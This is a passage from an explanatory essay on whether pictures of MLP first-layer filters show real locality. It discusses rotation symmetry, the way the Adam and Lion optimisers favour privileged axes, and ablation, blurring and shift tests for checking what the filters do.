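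With 1,024 units, a typical rotation gives each old filter a weight of about 1/32 in each new one. If the old filters were local, the new ones would cover the whole image and look much like noise. This network computes the same function with either set, so the function doesn't determine whether its first-layer filters are local. Ablation, which means switching off a unit to see whether accuracy falls, has the same problem here, because each unit is just one direction out of a continuous range of equally valid ones.

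The combined patterns from the previous section, which describe what the units inside the first block respond to, stay the same under this rotation because it cancels out when we multiply W₁Rᵀ by RW. A picture of these patterns shows what reaches a nonlinear function.

In the standard MLP, a rotation would change the network's outputs, because a nonlinear function acts on each first-layer unit. Even there, the network may not use a clear filter, because the later layers may give it little weight.

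### How an optimiser can favour particular axes

Many sets of filters can give the same function, but training may still favour some of them. Plain gradient descent does not, because if we rotate the starting weights, the trained weights are the same except for that rotation. Optimisers such as Adam and Lion rescale each weight's update separately, which breaks this symmetry.

The path Lion takes depends on the axes in which we store the weights. If the gradients for two units at one pixel are 4 and 1, plain gradient descent changes the two weights in the ratio 4 to 1. Lion uses only the signs (ignoring its running average), so it changes both weights by the same amount. If we describe the same two units in axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients become 3.5 and −2.1, and Lion moves one weight up and the other down by the same amount. In the original axes, this step changes only the first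 weight.

Such a preference seems to occur in language models. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studied the list of numbers that a transformer's layers pass to each other. As in the bottleneck MLP, each layer adds a correction to this list, and we can rotate the list and adjust the weights without changing the model's function, so no position should be special. Yet in a model with 200 million parameters, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 positions in a typical layer sometimes took extremely large values.

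Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis to test whether a representation has special axes. If it has none, its numbers should look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, with a kurtosis of about 3. They measured much higher values, but the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same representations.

They then looked for the cause by elimination:

- They replaced the normalisation with a version that has no special axes, and the extreme values remained.
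- They rotated a trained model's weights, and its loss barely changed, so rounding errors in the computation were an unlikely explanation.
- They trained new models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the list. These models were as good as the original, but the list no longer had special axes.

Adam was the most likely remaining cause, although Elhage and colleagues say they have not proved it. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains the difference between the optimisers in the same way. If we rotate a network's parameters, train it and then undo the rotation, stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

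Bachmann and colleagues trained with Lion, so their filters may also lie along special axes, but that would not necessarily make them local. In an update based on a single image, Lion changes a filter's weights by the same amount wherever the pixel is not zero, including weights far from any useful pattern. Lion's bias towards these axes could therefore hinder localisation as easily as help it.

We could run a simple check on the published bottleneck networks without any further training, by multiplying the first-layer matrix by many random rotations that leave the all-ones vector unchanged and measuring how local the filters are after each rotation. If the original filters were clearly more local than the rotated ones, training would have selected special axes. The local filters in the pictures would then be a result of training, even though the network could work without them.

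### What inspection is good for

None of this makes filter pictures worthless. They require only the weights, take seconds to draw, and can expose some mistakes that accuracy cannot.

For example, suppose a programming error scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way, after augmentation. Ivan's experiments confirmed that an MLP learns equally well from scrambled images, so its accuracy on test images scrambled the same way would look normal. The network would fail only on correctly ordered photographs. If its filters looked like noise while those of an earlier, correct run were smooth, the error would be obvious.

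Filter pictures can also show that training has barely begun. The best way to check is to save the initial weights and subtract them from the trained ones, which leaves only what training added. Units whose difference is close to zero have hardly learned anything. We should also look at the loss, because a frozen first layer gives a difference of zero even in a network that works well.

Filter pictures are most informative when they compare runs that differ in only one respect, and Bachmann and colleagues' comparison with and without augmentation comes close to this. For a bottleneck MLP, however, the pictures can't show whether augmentation changed the first layer's function or only rotated the axes along which the filters lie. Comparing the energy profiles would help, because if they differ, a rotation can't be the whole explanation. Identical profiles, though, would not prove that the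 functions are the same.

Pictures can also help explain another test's result. After Pellegrini and Biroli found that accuracy depended most on the units with the most remaining connections, they drew these units' masks and saw the local patterns. For some of these units, they also looked up the three images that activated each unit most strongly. These images shared local details, such as an edge in one place, that were not directly related to the images' classes. Neither step required more than a trained network and some images.

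### Tests that go beyond the picture

To find out whether a network relies on its local filters, we can switch them off and measure the loss of accuracy. It is better to replace a unit's output with its average over many images than with zero, which may be an unusual value for that unit. For comparison, we should do the same to an equal number of non-local units whose outputs vary by about the same amount, because local units may simply respond more strongly than others. In the bottleneck MLP, the test should use the units inside the first block, for the reason given above.

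A related test keeps all the units but sets the weights outside each filter's bright spot to zero. If the spot is what matters, accuracy should hardly change, and it should fall sharply when we zero the spot instead. Weights that look faint can still matter together. In the earlier example, where an 8 × 8 patch had three times the standard deviation of the noise around it, the background held most of the squared weight.

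Smoothing the filters tests whether the grain in a picture has a function. We don't even need to change the weights. If B is a symmetrical blur, then

(Bw) · x = w · (Bx)

so blurring the filters has the same effect as blurring the images. We can therefore show the network slightly blurred images and see what happens. If accuracy stays the same, the grain is irrelevant to the network's decisions, whether it is left over from the random start or not. If accuracy falls on the training images but not on new ones, the grain probably helps the network to recall individual training images. A fall on both would mean that the network uses fine detail to recognise objects.

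We can check judgements made by eye by mixing the trained filters with copies whose pixels we have shuffled, drawing them all on the same scale, and asking somebody who doesn't know which is which to sort them. If that person does no better than chance, the pictures contain no visible spatial structure. Bilinear MLPs, which Pearce and colleagues studied, can be analysed more thoroughly because we can calculate the exact contribution of each pattern to a class score from their weights. Ordinary MLPs don't allow this exact breakdown, so we have to test them on images.

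Finally, local filters are not evidence that a network can recognize an object wherever it appears. A unit with a filter 8 pixels wide no longer responds to a small object that has moved 10 pixels away, while the response of a smooth filter covering the whole image may barely change. A CNN can handle the move because it applies the same filter at every position and later layers combine the responses. An MLP would have to learn a copy of the filter for each position and how to combine their responses.

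Some evidence suggests that Bachmann and colleagues' MLPs did so only in part. The researchers averaged the predictions of their 12-block network, trained with augmentation, over 100 random crops of each test image. Accuracy rose from 43.3% to 51.5% on ImageNet-1k, where objects are often off-centre, but only from 94.2% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10, where they are usually in the middle. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that MLPs have trouble locating the object. But averaging many predictions can also help for other reasons, and the crops may change the object's size as well as its position.

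We can measure sensitivity to shifts more directly by cutting two 64 × 64 pixel windows, a few pixels apart, from each 80 × 80 pixel photograph and recording how often the network assigns them to different classes. Repeating this for shifts of 1 to 16 pixels gives a curve for each network, which we can compare with the curve for a CNN of similar accuracy. If augmentation made an MLP's predictions much steadier without making its combined patterns more local, the network would have learned to tolerate shifts in a way that pictures of its filters don't show.
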